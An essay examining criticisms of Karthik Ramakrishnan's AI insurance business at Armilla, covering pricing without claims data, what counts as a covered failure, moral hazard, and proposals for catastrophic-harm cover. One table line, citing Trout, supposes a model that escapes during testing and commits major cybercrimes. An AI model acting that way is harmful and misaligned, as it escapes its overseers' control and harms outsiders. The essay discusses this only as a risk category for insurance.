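# Criticisms of Karthik Ramakrishnan's approach to insuring AI

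## What Ramakrishnan proposes and how Armilla's insurance works

Karthik Ramakrishnan is the co-founder and chief executive of Armilla AI, a Toronto company that tests AI systems and sells insurance against their failures. A business pays a yearly premium. If its chatbot or loan model goes wrong and a customer sues, insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, pay its legal costs and damages up to a limit. Ramakrishnan argues that such insurance gives companies the confidence to adopt AI and makes AI safer. Critics of AI insurance doubt that anyone can price the risk, that insured companies will stay careful, and that insurers could survive a failure that hits many of them at once.

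### The argument

Before moving into insurance, Ramakrishnan led an analytics practice at Deloitte Canada and headed advisory work at Element AI, a Canadian AI company. Armilla began as a testing business. Ramakrishnan told RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, that the idea grew out of work with Singapore's monetary authority on how banks should check their models. Risk teams checked models by hand, and validating an important one could take six months or more. In the same interview, he said he did not think regulation was necessarily the answer. He hoped developers would make a habit of testing every version of a model.

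Ramakrishnan told the actuary Daniel Drabik, in *Insurance for AI?*, that the insurance idea came from two sets of conversations. While he was building AI applications with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio between 2017 and 2019, clients kept objecting that the systems were probabilistic. Such a system computes a likely answer from patterns in data, so some of its answers will be wrong even when nothing has broken. Friends in the insurance industry then pointed out that if AI took over a company's processes, insurers would have to reassess that company. Ramakrishnan concluded that "AI needed insurance". To illustrate the danger, he gives the example of an AI that adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim and passes the $100,000 figure to other automated systems, which act on it.

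He then argues that nobody knows who pays for such an error. In an October 2024 interview that Armilla (2024) republished, he went through the older policies. Cyber insurance covers break-ins and leaks, but a chatbot that invents a discount involves neither. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a company's services or products were faulty. It might cover AI, but the policies neither expressly include nor exclude it, which insurers call silent AI cover. Armilla sells the alternative, affirmative AI cover, which expressly includes losses caused by AI.

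Armilla made the same case to brokers at more length in *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025). An insurer might treat a model's poor performance as an inherent defect, or refuse to pay once a customer has modified the vendor's model. Companies that only use AI typically carry no technology E&O cover. Even policies that expressly cover AI can have low limits. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a general policy worth $5 million might cap cover for AI losses at $25,000 (*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, 2025, reposted by Armilla). Lockton offers Armilla's policies to its clients, so Gill is not a disinterested source, but the figure is specific enough for a buyer to check against a real policy.

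Ramakrishnan also argues that insurance helps businesses adopt AI. When Armilla (2025) launched its liability policy, he said that clear cover gives businesses "the confidence to innovate responsibly". *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, part of Armilla's sales material, tells AI vendors that large customers now demand proof of AI insurance before they sign. It cites a Geneva Association survey in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers signalled a need for dedicated cover for generative AI, though this doesn't show that they would buy a policy.

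The safety half of the argument is less developed. In the announcement by Chaucer (2025), the lead insurer behind the liability policy, Ramakrishnan spoke of "our mission to make AI safer for everyone". He planned to do this with Armilla's methods for finding and reducing weaknesses in AI systems, which he said the company was now applying through insurance. On this account, most of the safety benefit would have to come from the testing.

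### From the test to the payment

An insured company pays a premium, and in return the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. The limit is the most the policy will pay. The retention (called the "deductible" on Armilla's own pages) is the part of a loss that the insured company pays itself. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the policy. Underwriting happens before the policy is issued, when the insurer decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

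Armilla starts its underwriting by testing the AI system. Ramakrishnan considers robustness the most important thing to measure, so testers feed the model data unlike anything in its training. A model that handles this data well is a better risk than one that, in his words to The Insurer TV, "loses its mind". The testers also measure accuracy and fairness. Armilla says it has completed more than 500 evaluations.

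The test result then has to become a probability. Ramakrishnan says that Armilla can "project out the probability of that model failing", as Thaler reported in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims* (2025), and can estimate the losses that would follow in a given industry and use. Insurers ordinarily get both numbers from years of past claims, and Armilla claims to manage without them. What an underwriter does with the two numbers is simple in outline. If *p* is the yearly chance of a failure, *L* the loss it would cause and *R* the retention, the insurer expects to pay

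*p* × (*L* − *R*)

a year, so long as *L* − *R* stays below the limit. Take, with invented figures, a 2% chance of a $1 million loss and a retention of $50,000. The expected payment is $19,000, and the premium must exceed that to cover expenses and profit. If the true chance is 6%, the same policy costs the insurer $57,000 a year on average, so everything depends on *p*.

Armilla's underwriters also look at the customer's governance documents and at Armilla's collection of AI lawsuits, incidents and regulations, and they can turn a customer down. Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times that his firm would not cover systems it judged too prone to breakdown.

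Prices are available for an earlier product, the performance warranty. *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), from the broker One80 Intermediaries, sets the premium at 3–5% of the model's subscription price, the limit at the model's annual cost and the retention at zero. The assessment costs another $10,000 to $20,000. For a model that costs $200,000 a year, the buyer pays a premium of $6,000 to $10,000 and can get back at most $200,000. The assessment costs at least as much as the insurance unless several buyers of the same model share it. Before expenses, the insurers break even if they refund the full price on one contract in 33 at the 3% premium, or one in 20 at the 5% premium.

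The same sheet excludes failures caused by data unlike the data Armilla tested, changes the vendor makes to the model, use outside the agreed purpose, and cyberattacks or deliberate attempts to fool the model. These exclusions keep the insured system close to the tested one, but they also leave many of the ways AI goes wrong in practice uncovered.

Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers who bear the losses. Since 2024 it has been a coverholder, a status such firms can hold at Lloyd's. The insurers, called carriers, supply the capacity, which is the amount of money they are willing to put at risk on this kind of cover. The carriers for the liability policy are Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. If Armilla's estimate of *p* is wrong, those three lose money first, and Armilla then has to persuade them to keep supplying capacity.

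### From warranty to liability policy

According to Lloyd's, Armilla designed both of its products in 2023 at the Lloyd's Lab, the market's programme for start-ups. Armilla launched the warranty that September (Armilla, 2023). If a tested product missed its performance targets, the buyer got the licence fee back. An early customer, BUDDI AI, promised hospitals that it would code over 70% of their patient charts automatically at 95% accuracy, and the warranty backed that promise. "We know that no AI model is 100% perfect," Ramakrishnan said at the time. Armilla still sells the warranty, now backed by Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re.

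Unlike a refund, the liability policy of April 2025 covers a company's legal costs and damages when a third party suffers harm because an AI system underperforms. Chaucer described it as cover for hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift (a decline in performance after deployment, as a system's data or surroundings change) and other departures from expected behaviour. Armilla (2026) raised the limit to US$25 million per organisation in January. The company's current product page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, also lists a limit of US$5 million per model, so a company whose losses all come from one chatbot can collect at most a fifth of the organisation-wide limit.

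The newest addition is Vanguard AI, which Chaucer and Armilla launched in February 2026. It pairs two policies. Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O policy, with US$10 million of cyber limits, pays when hackers break in, systems go down or a technology service fails. Armilla's policy, with US$25 million or more, pays when the AI itself errs and no cyber event has occurred. If an incident involves both, rules agreed in advance divide the claim according to the harm each part caused. Ramakrishnan said customers would avoid "post-loss debates" about which policy applies (Armilla, 2026). This benefits customers because two insurers can each argue that the other should pay. It also suits Chaucer, whose head of cyber, Piers Tuggey, worries about AI losses falling under policies that weren't priced for them.

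### What counts as a failure

The May 2025 Financial Times article gives the clearest account of when the liability policy pays. The insurer must judge that the AI system has fallen below initial expectations, and a mistake alone is not enough. Armilla's example was a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first and only 85% later. Ramakrishnan said Armilla first tests a model, satisfies itself about the "probability of degradation", and pays out if the model's performance then declines.

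Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a month. At 95% accuracy it gets about 50 wrong, and at 85% about 150, so a fall of ten points triples the errors. Luck cannot explain a change of that size, because a chatbot still performing at 95% would nearly always make between 35 and 65 errors, if the errors are independent. A single error is no evidence of decline, since a chatbot that performs exactly as tested has a 64% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in any twenty. The example leaves open whether the policy, once triggered, pays for claims over all 150 wrong answers, which matters a great deal to the customer. About 50 of them would have occurred anyway, and nobody can say which.

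The Air Canada case shows what this trigger leaves out. In November 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, which the airline's rules did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

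The tribunal reached that result on one answer to one customer. It had no figures on how often the chatbot was right and didn't need them. Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered the airline's loss *if* the chatbot had performed worse than expected. An airline whose chatbot was 95% accurate in testing and stayed 95% accurate in use would owe Moffatt the money but could not claim it from the insurer. The sum was probably small enough to fall within the retention anyway. Whether the policy covers a loss also depends on which questions are used to measure accuracy. If the chatbot gave every bereaved customer the same wrong answer, its accuracy on bereavement fares was zero, but its accuracy across all questions may hardly have changed.

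By early 2026 Armilla was describing broader cover. In January it announced the policy as "all-risks", which in insurance usually means covering every cause of loss that the policy does not exclude, and listed losses from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance". The "or" suggests that a hallucination would count even without a measured decline. The following month Lockton Re (2026), a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, published a report written with Armilla. According to Carrier Management's summary, affirmative AI cover typically has an "all-risk" basis and covers liability from model error. The report also described underwriting each model against a "target model metric", which is much closer to the 95% of the earlier example.

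Armilla's current pages are unclear on whether an AI's accuracy must fall before the policy pays. One sample claim on the product page closely resembles the Air Canada case and involves no fall in accuracy. A retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that does not exist, customers bring a class action, and the policy covers the settlement. In another sample claim, a purchasing agent's order accuracy falls below an agreed "Model Metric", and the policy covers the clients' extra costs. On a separate page, *Protecting AI Pioneers*, Armilla still ties five of its six kinds of cover to "underperformance", but gives errors, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations as examples of it.

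On balance, these descriptions suggest that the broader reading is right, at least for a chatbot that misinforms many customers, and that the measured threshold still applies to systems whose policies name one. They leave unclear whether a single wrong answer from an otherwise sound chatbot would now be covered. Armilla warns on its website that its descriptions do not amend any actual policy, so a buyer concerned about a case like Air Canada's would need to see the clause itself.

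### The objections

With few past claims to learn from, an underwriter may misjudge *p*, the chance of failure. Adverse selection, the tendency of those with the worst risks to be the keenest buyers of insurance, would make that mistake more expensive. Insurance may also create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss, which would undercut Ramakrishnan's claim about safety. Even if insured companies do become more careful, a policy that stops at US$25 million gives them little reason to guard against far larger harms. Many of Armilla's customers may also build on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many companies' products. One fault in it could cause correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once. Many insurers are already excluding AI from their policies, as CSIS describes in *The Insurance Industry's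 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Most of these critics write about AI insurance in general and do not mention Ramakrishnan or Armilla. Their arguments apply to his approach only where Armilla's policies have the features they criticise.

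## Pricing AI risk without a history of claims

A motor insurer knows roughly how many of its customers will crash next year and what the repairs will cost, because it has records of many thousands of crashes. Estimates based on only a few claims are much less precise. An insurer that saw four claims last year can be 95% confident only that the underlying rate is between about one and ten a year. With 400 claims, the range is roughly 360 to 440, which is within about 10% of the count. Sellers of AI insurance are much closer to having four claims than 400. The few AI losses on record also differ enormously in size, and many came from systems that their owners have since changed or replaced.

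### The precedent of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy, base their version of the objection on cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They recount that American companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other cyber incidents, and most kept quiet about the rest for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Insurers therefore began by covering data breaches, for which they had some figures. They later covered more kinds of incident and built up their own claims records, but the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 still surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

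Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble. The law seldom requires companies to report AI failures, and sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved, as when a hacker uses a model to write malware. In a companion essay, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they add that the known harms are few and unrepresentative, mostly ones that companies could not hide. Insurers' own claims files may not supply the missing data, because a detailed incident report can help the next plaintiff sue the policyholder.

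The comparison is weakest for ransomware, because criminals change their methods to get round new defences, whereas many AI errors are accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could make AI losses easier to predict, but think the technology changes too fast for it to help much outside narrow, established uses. They make exceptions for crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide, and for narrow performance guarantees, which a few insurers have sold for years. Armilla's warranty is such a guarantee, so the objection applies much more to its liability policy, though neither essay names the company.

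### What underwriters know

The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers in the Lloyd's market, had no underwriting or claims data on AI, so it surveyed its members in mid-2025. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The association had written 65 loss scenarios and analysed the four that drew the most responses. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI.

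In the scenario closest to Armilla's business, an AI gives a company's clients bad advice. Of those who answered, 58% thought a loss might reach the full policy limit, but that is at most eleven people, since no scenario had more than 19 responses. For downtime caused by an AI malfunction, over a third expected a loss of around 15% of the limit, and a quarter thought it might reach the whole limit. Underwriters who disagree this much about the size of a loss would charge the same customer very different premiums.

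CSIS cites the survey as confirmation that insurers cannot see the risk they are taking on. But only 18% of responses called customers' management of AI risk inadequate, and the association describes the overall level of concern as modest. It suggests that a firm's reliance on AI may resemble its reliance on junior staff. If so, insurers could draw on decades of claims over human mistakes, although AI can repeat a mistake across thousands of clients much faster than a junior employee can. The respondents also had little basis for their confidence. On the bad-advice scenario, 89% called existing risk management adequate, while a third did not know whether customers were testing their AI adequately.

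The size of losses is as uncertain as their frequency. CSIS lists four cases:

- C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot
- $25 million that Arup, an engineering firm, lost to a deepfake imitating its executives
- a $110 million claim that Google's AI Overviews were defamatory
- $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case

With no stable average loss, CSIS concludes, "the premium is a guess".

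That list overstates the problem for Armilla. CSIS treats all four cases as the same failure, a system confidently generating false content, but the Arup deepfake did what its makers wanted and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. The Google figure is a plaintiff's demand. Armilla's carriers also pay no more than US$5 million for any one model. Their payouts could therefore range from a few hundred dollars to US$5 million, and they still have to work out where in that range a typical claim will fall.

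### Ramakrishnan's answer

Ramakrishnan does not dispute that the claims history is missing, but he says Armilla can do without it because the company can "look into that risk, at the source of that risk", meaning the model. Armilla stress-tests the model and compares the result with its earlier work. "We've deployed hundreds of solutions," he said in the interview that Thaler reported, adding that Armilla had tested many of them and had "a ton of data" on how likely failures are in different industries and uses, and on what they might cost.

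Ramakrishnan also says that established insurers rely on a rule of thumb. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* supports him. Technology companies can buy ordinary errors and omissions (E&O) cover with an AI clause added. The insurer bases the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and never examines the model. Armilla's method is clearly better than this.

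Armilla's white paper *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) concedes an "absence of historical data on AI-related failures, liabilities, and claims", but argues that past claims would be a poor guide anyway, because courts rule on models that companies deployed years earlier. The ransomware surge partly supports this, since cyber insurers had claims records by 2019 and the records misled them. But inspecting customers' computers would not have predicted the surge either, because the change came from the attackers.

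Armilla combines its tests with a database of US lawsuits and enforcement actions over AI. Ramakrishnan said the combination gives "both hindsight and foresight" (Armilla (2025)), but the database provides little hindsight. The white paper lists 189 matters since 2012, and only 5% of the cases Armilla examined, about ten, concern hallucinations or misrepresentations. CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of some 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses in 2025 alone. Either the two figures measure different things or Armilla's database misses most of the cases, and an underwriter would get very different claim rates from each.

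Ramakrishnan was more cautious when speaking to actuaries. He told Drabik that "a lot of data is needed" to predict confidently how a model will fail. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, by his colleagues Dawson and Wahl (2026), summarises outside research to similar effect, saying that actuaries often have to use assumptions and proxy data where loss records are thin. These remarks are compatible with his answer if he means data from tests, since Armilla can produce more of it at any time by running the model again. Armilla has no such way to get more data from lawsuits, so his answer works only if test results can substitute for them.

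### From errors to claims

An illustrative calculation shows how far they can. For a chatbot, before any retention or limit,

expected yearly cost = interactions × error rate × share of errors that lead to a claim × average claim.

Suppose the chatbot handles 100,000 interactions a year. All the figures below are invented.

| Error rate | Errors per claim | Average claim | Claims a year | Expected cost |
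|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | $50,000 | 0.5 | $25,000 |
| 2.5% | 10,000 | $50,000 | 0.25 | $12,500 |
| 5% | 1,000 | $50,000 | 5 | $250,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | $200,000 | 5 | $1,000,000 |

Testing measures the error rate, and halving that rate saves $12,500. A change in the share of errors that lead to a claim adds $225,000, and no test of the model reveals that change. Testers can narrow the uncertainty somewhat by separating serious errors from trivial ones, since a wrong loan decision is more likely to end in court than a wrong opening time. But they cannot observe whether a customer will act on the error, lose money, notice why and hire a lawyer. Armilla's database doesn't supply the share of errors that lead to a claim either, because it records lawsuits and nobody has counted the errors that never led to one.

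The same formula explains why the warranty is easier to price. The warranty only refunds the licence fee, so nobody has to sue and the insurer knows the size of the payment in advance. This removes the last two factors and leaves the model's performance, which a good test can help assess. When Armilla moved to liability insurance in 2025, it took on both of those factors, which its tests do not measure.

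An insurer could learn some of this fairly quickly from experience. Twenty customers like the one in the table would bring about ten claims a year at the lower claim rate and a hundred at the higher one, so the insurer could soon tell which rate was closer. But lawsuits can take years to arrive, and the insurer has to set a price before then. If it thinks the two rates are equally likely, it expects to pay $137,500 a year. A company whose users rarely complain would find a price based on that figure expensive and might not buy, while one already settling complaints would consider it a bargain. This is adverse selection, and testing would not prevent it here because both chatbots have a 5% error rate.

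### Rare failures and weak tests

For rare, serious failures, even the error rate is hard to establish. Suppose testers run a chatbot 10,000 times and it never reveals another customer's medical records. If the true rate of such leaks is *r*, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − *r*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. This is an example of the statistical rule of three, which says that after *n* tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. At 100,000 interactions a year, a rate of 0.03% means 30 leaks. If each led to a $50,000 claim, the yearly cost would be $1.5 million, so a perfect test result is consistent with yearly claims of anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million. Lowering the upper limit to one leak a year would take 300,000 clean tests.

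The rule also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but Ramakrishnan's stress tests are designed not to. A model that fails on a tenth of unfamiliar inputs may be a good risk or a terrible one, depending on how often such inputs occur in practice, which the tests cannot measure. An update to the model can also make earlier results obsolete.

In June 2026 the broker Gallagher Re published a warning about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), these tests are "not designed to predict real-world loss". Scores on several benchmarks are now close to the maximum, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 95% on a science test and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about 98% on a programming test, so they no longer separate good risks from bad. Developers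 also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises the scores without making the models more reliable.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Armilla. Gallagher Re wants evaluators to use real-world inputs, try to make systems fail, and test again as models change (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Armilla's white paper describes much the same approach, with datasets built for the particular risk and simulated attacks. But this testing is expensive. Gallagher Re noted that running one independent set of benchmarks on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost just under $5,000. Two such runs would use up the whole premium on the $200,000 warranty described earlier.

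Gallagher Re was also concerned about restricted models such as Mythos, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," said Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security. This is less of an obstacle for Armilla than it sounds, because a customer with access to a restricted model could let Armilla test the finished product, unless the developer's terms forbid it. Armilla would still have no earlier results from the same model for comparison.

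Insurance Thought Leadership criticizes Armilla by name, along with a competitor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Some policies pay out when an agreed measurement, such as the wind speed recorded by a public weather station, crosses a threshold, and both sides can check the reading. But a chatbot's hallucination rate has no fixed value, because it changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it. In the table above, a harder set of questions that doubled the measured error rate would double the expected cost, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

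### The missing track record

Armilla could answer much of this criticism by showing that its predictions come true. It does not appear to have published a record of claims paid, a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) or a comparison of its estimates with later failures. The sample claims on its home page are labelled "illustrative".

Armilla's 500 or so evaluations would be enough for a useful comparison, even without decades of data. If Armilla had estimated a 2% chance of failure within a year for each system and then followed them all, it should have seen about ten failures. Thirty would suggest that the true rate was nearer 6%, which in the earlier example tripled the cost of the policy. This would test Armilla's estimates of the chance of failure, the part of the method in which Ramakrishnan expresses most confidence, but the cost of each failure would remain uncertain.

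The carriers presumably see figures that the public does not, and they let Armilla raise its limit in January 2026, which is mild evidence in Armilla's favour. But the liability policy had been on sale for nine months (Armilla, 2026), and few lawsuits over its first customers' errors could have finished by then.

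## Whether insurance makes AI safer, and against which harms

Ramakrishnan says Armilla's mission is to make AI safer, but moral hazard could make insured companies more careless.

### Why an insured company might skip a safeguard

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs an AI system with a 4% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss. A team that checks the system's riskiest outputs would cost $100,000 a year and cut that chance to 2%. Without insurance, the company hires the team because it reduces expected losses by $200,000 a year, which is $100,000 more than it costs.

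If the company has a policy with a $1 million retention and full cover above that, hiring the team reduces its own expected losses only from $40,000 to $20,000, and it won't spend $100,000 to save $20,000. The other $180,000 of benefit goes to the insurer, whose expected payments fall from $360,000 to $180,000. If the insurer can verify that the team exists, and cuts the premium by $180,000 in return, the company again saves $200,000 and hires the team.

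An insurer that cannot verify this will assume neglect and charge a higher premium. Excluding the insurer's expenses and profit, the company then pays $400,000 a year in premium and retained losses. If the insurer could verify the team, the company would pay $300,000, including the team's wages, and the accident would be half as likely.

An imperfect check can be good enough. Any discount above $80,000 makes the team worth hiring, so an insurer that was only 50% sure the team made a difference could offer $90,000, and hiring the team would still be worthwhile. But if the team cost $190,000, still less than the $200,000 it saves, the discount would have to exceed $170,000, and the insurer would need to be about 95% sure. Insurance with imperfect checks therefore preserves safeguards that save far more than they cost, but discourages those that save only slightly more.

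Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that moral hazard depends mainly on how much the policy covers. If the whole $10 million loss came from one chatbot, Armilla's limit of US$5 million per model would leave the company with at least half of it. The team would then save the company about $100,000, which is what the team costs. Low limits keep customers careful only because they leave them with much of the loss they wanted to insure.

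Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a competitor of Armilla, but he finished this research before joining and AIUC did not fund it.

### What cyber insurers failed to check

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers will manage the verification, because cyber insurers mostly didn't. Cyber insurers' standard tool is a long questionnaire, on which a customer can truthfully say that it uses encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) even if it has set them up badly. Since insurers could not tell careful customers from careless ones, they based most premiums on revenue and industry, which would mean no discount in the example above.

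Many insurers kept using questionnaires even though better methods existed, because they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff expect clients and brokers to put the same pressure on AI insurers. Armilla already competes with insurers that never look at a customer's model.

Insurers also didn't know which safeguards to reward. Their claims files often don't record what protections a company had when hackers got in. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on what works beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

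Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the big cloud companies, and agree on requiring a few controls such as multi-factor authentication. He also defends crude pricing based on a company's size and scale of use. Such pricing doesn't reward care, but it makes a company pay more as it deploys more AI, which discourages reckless expansion.

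This correction is fair, but it shows that insurers adopted better checks, not that their customers suffered fewer break-ins as a result. Car insurance provides more direct evidence, which is mixed. Trout cites one study that found strong signs of moral hazard as more drivers became insured. In another, by Jin and Vasserman, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Insurance seems to improve behaviour when customers know the insurer is monitoring them.

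### Armilla's case for evidence

Armilla's fullest reply comes from Ramakrishnan's colleagues Dawson and Wahl, who write that insurers "don't underwrite intention, they underwrite evidence". Armilla's underwriters consider its own tests as well as outside audits and certificates, including alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Dawson and Wahl say that Armilla sets its terms and prices to reflect this evidence, so that its insurance "rewards prevention". Chaucer's refusal to insure systems prone to breakdown, which Tom Graham described, is a blunter incentive.

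This is a good answer to the problem with questionnaires, but it also solves the pricing problem only if the discounts are large enough, and Dawson and Wahl give no figures. In the example, the company will hire the team only if the discount exceeds $80,000, or 22% of its $360,000 premium.

An evaluation before the policy starts also cannot stop a company from cutting back afterwards. The company could hire the team for the assessment, collect the $180,000 discount and then disband the team, saving $100,000 in wages while adding only $20,000 to its own expected losses. The temptation is greater when the policy covers a decline in a model's performance from its tested level, because the customer partly controls whether that happens. Monitoring and retraining cost money, and the insurer pays for much of the damage if the customer neglects them.

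Gemma Galdon-Clavell runs Eticas, an AI auditing firm that partners with Armilla. In *From Audit to Insurance*, she told Dawson (2026) that most safety work happens early in development, while risks re-emerge whenever somebody retrains a model or adapts it to a new setting. "A good engine does not guarantee that a car is safe," she said. Eticas sells continuous monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But making such monitoring a condition of cover would help Armilla address moral hazard much better than testing at the start.

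The ISO certificate adds less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other standards and frameworks, and finds that it requires companies to test reliability but sets no minimum score and never mentions hallucinations. In principle, a company could document its tests properly, find that its chatbot invents a tenth of its answers, and still qualify. AIUC maintains one of the rival standards, AIUC-1, which does set minimum scores, and the report discloses this conflict of interest. Galdon-Clavell, who does not share that conflict, similarly says that most standards either deal with an organization's governance instead of its product's safety, or demand niche measurements that do little for safety. A certificate probably shows that a customer is organized, but Armilla has to use its own tests to find out whether the product works.

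### Fewer lawsuits or fewer errors

Armilla's liability policy pays legal costs and damages, so its insurers save money whenever customers lose fewer lawsuits, even if the AI hasn't improved. In the formula from the previous section, halving the share of errors that lead to a claim saves as much as halving the error rate. A disclaimer or a clause requiring private arbitration may halve that share for much less than it costs to build a better chatbot.

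Schwarcz and Wolff say this happened in cyber insurance. Insurers brought lawyers in early after a break-in so that future plaintiffs couldn't obtain the findings, while the customer's defences stayed much the same. Some lawyers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, so it couldn't learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to favour similar legal help and "symbolic safeguards". Trout is much more hopeful about insurance in general, but he agrees that this is its worst failure.

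Trout's remedy is clearer liability. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers gained little by arguing over blame, and their inspectors worked on making machinery safer. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though partly because the machines were improving anyway. Both Trout and his opponents also support disclosure rules such as California's 2025 law, but that law applies to large AI developers and would reveal little about a retailer's chatbot.

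Armilla has one advantage over an ordinary liability insurer because its tests measure errors, which a customer cannot reduce by adding a disclaimer. Armilla would still gain from the disclaimer, but it also has a reason to care about the error rate.

Ramakrishnan argues that insurance helps businesses adopt AI, but wider adoption could increase total harm even if each system became safer. If insurance halved chatbots' error rate but tripled their use, the total number of errors would rise by half. That could still be an improvement if the chatbots replaced people who made more mistakes. But evidence that individual systems had improved wouldn't be enough to show that insurance had reduced harm.

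### Where insurance can reduce harm

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to identify when insurers' checks do more good than moral hazard does harm. He reasons that if a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance cannot improve on it. Insurers can help only where something has distorted the company's incentives, and only if they make the effort.

Bankruptcy is the standard example. Suppose the company described earlier owns only $2 million. It can lose no more than that, even in a $10 million loss, so the checking team saves it just $40,000 and it wouldn't hire the team even if it were uninsured. If an insurer verified the team and set the premium accordingly, the team would be worth hiring. But the company would never choose to buy the insurance, because having both insurance and the team costs $300,000 a year, while having neither costs it $80,000 a year in expected losses. Somebody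 therefore has to require the insurance. If large customers do demand proof of cover, as Armilla says, they give small vendors a reason to be careful that the law alone does not.

Trout then sorts accidents by size and by who suffers. His examples for advanced AI are:

| | Customers suffer ("product accidents") | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted material |
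| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down systems across many companies | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Trout sees the most room for insurers in rare disasters that harm outsiders. Companies already have some reason to look after customers, who can take their business elsewhere after a bad experience, but outsiders can't put that pressure on them. Companies also tend to neglect disasters that have never happened, especially young companies racing for market share. Studies of pollution insurance support the distinction. According to Trout, cover for frequent small pollution sometimes made matters worse, or at best helped a little, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced the harm.

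Most of Armilla's sample claims belong in the top left-hand cell, where Trout expects insurance to change little in either direction. This seriously challenges Ramakrishnan's claim about safety, even coming from a competitor, because it applies equally to AIUC, which also sells cover for everyday AI failures.

The same framework leaves open the possibility that Armilla makes AI safer in some cases. Trout accepts that insurers can help a good product stand out, because a warranty from somebody with money at stake is more believable than the maker's own promises. Armilla's warranty does this. The companies Armilla insures might also harm people who are not their customers. Dawson lists "biased or harmful outputs" among the risks that Armilla covers. A job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere, and may never learn why they were rejected.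 The market does little to protect such people, so an insurer that insisted on tests for bias could help them more than it would help a shopper who was misquoted a refund.

### Proposals for catastrophic harm

Unlike Armilla's policy, Trout's proposal for the largest harms would require the few companies developing the most advanced models to carry insurance against specified catastrophes, with limits of around $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude the collapse of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Developers also could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since such a subsidiary would be a poor check on its owner.

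Ordinary insurers would not sell this. Trout estimates from conversations with them that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, but probably not much more than $500 million. The annual premium would be 6–10% of the limit, or $18–30 million for $300 million of cover. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others and to fund safety research that benefits them all. If developers refused, the government could push insurers into a joint pool, with higher premiums.

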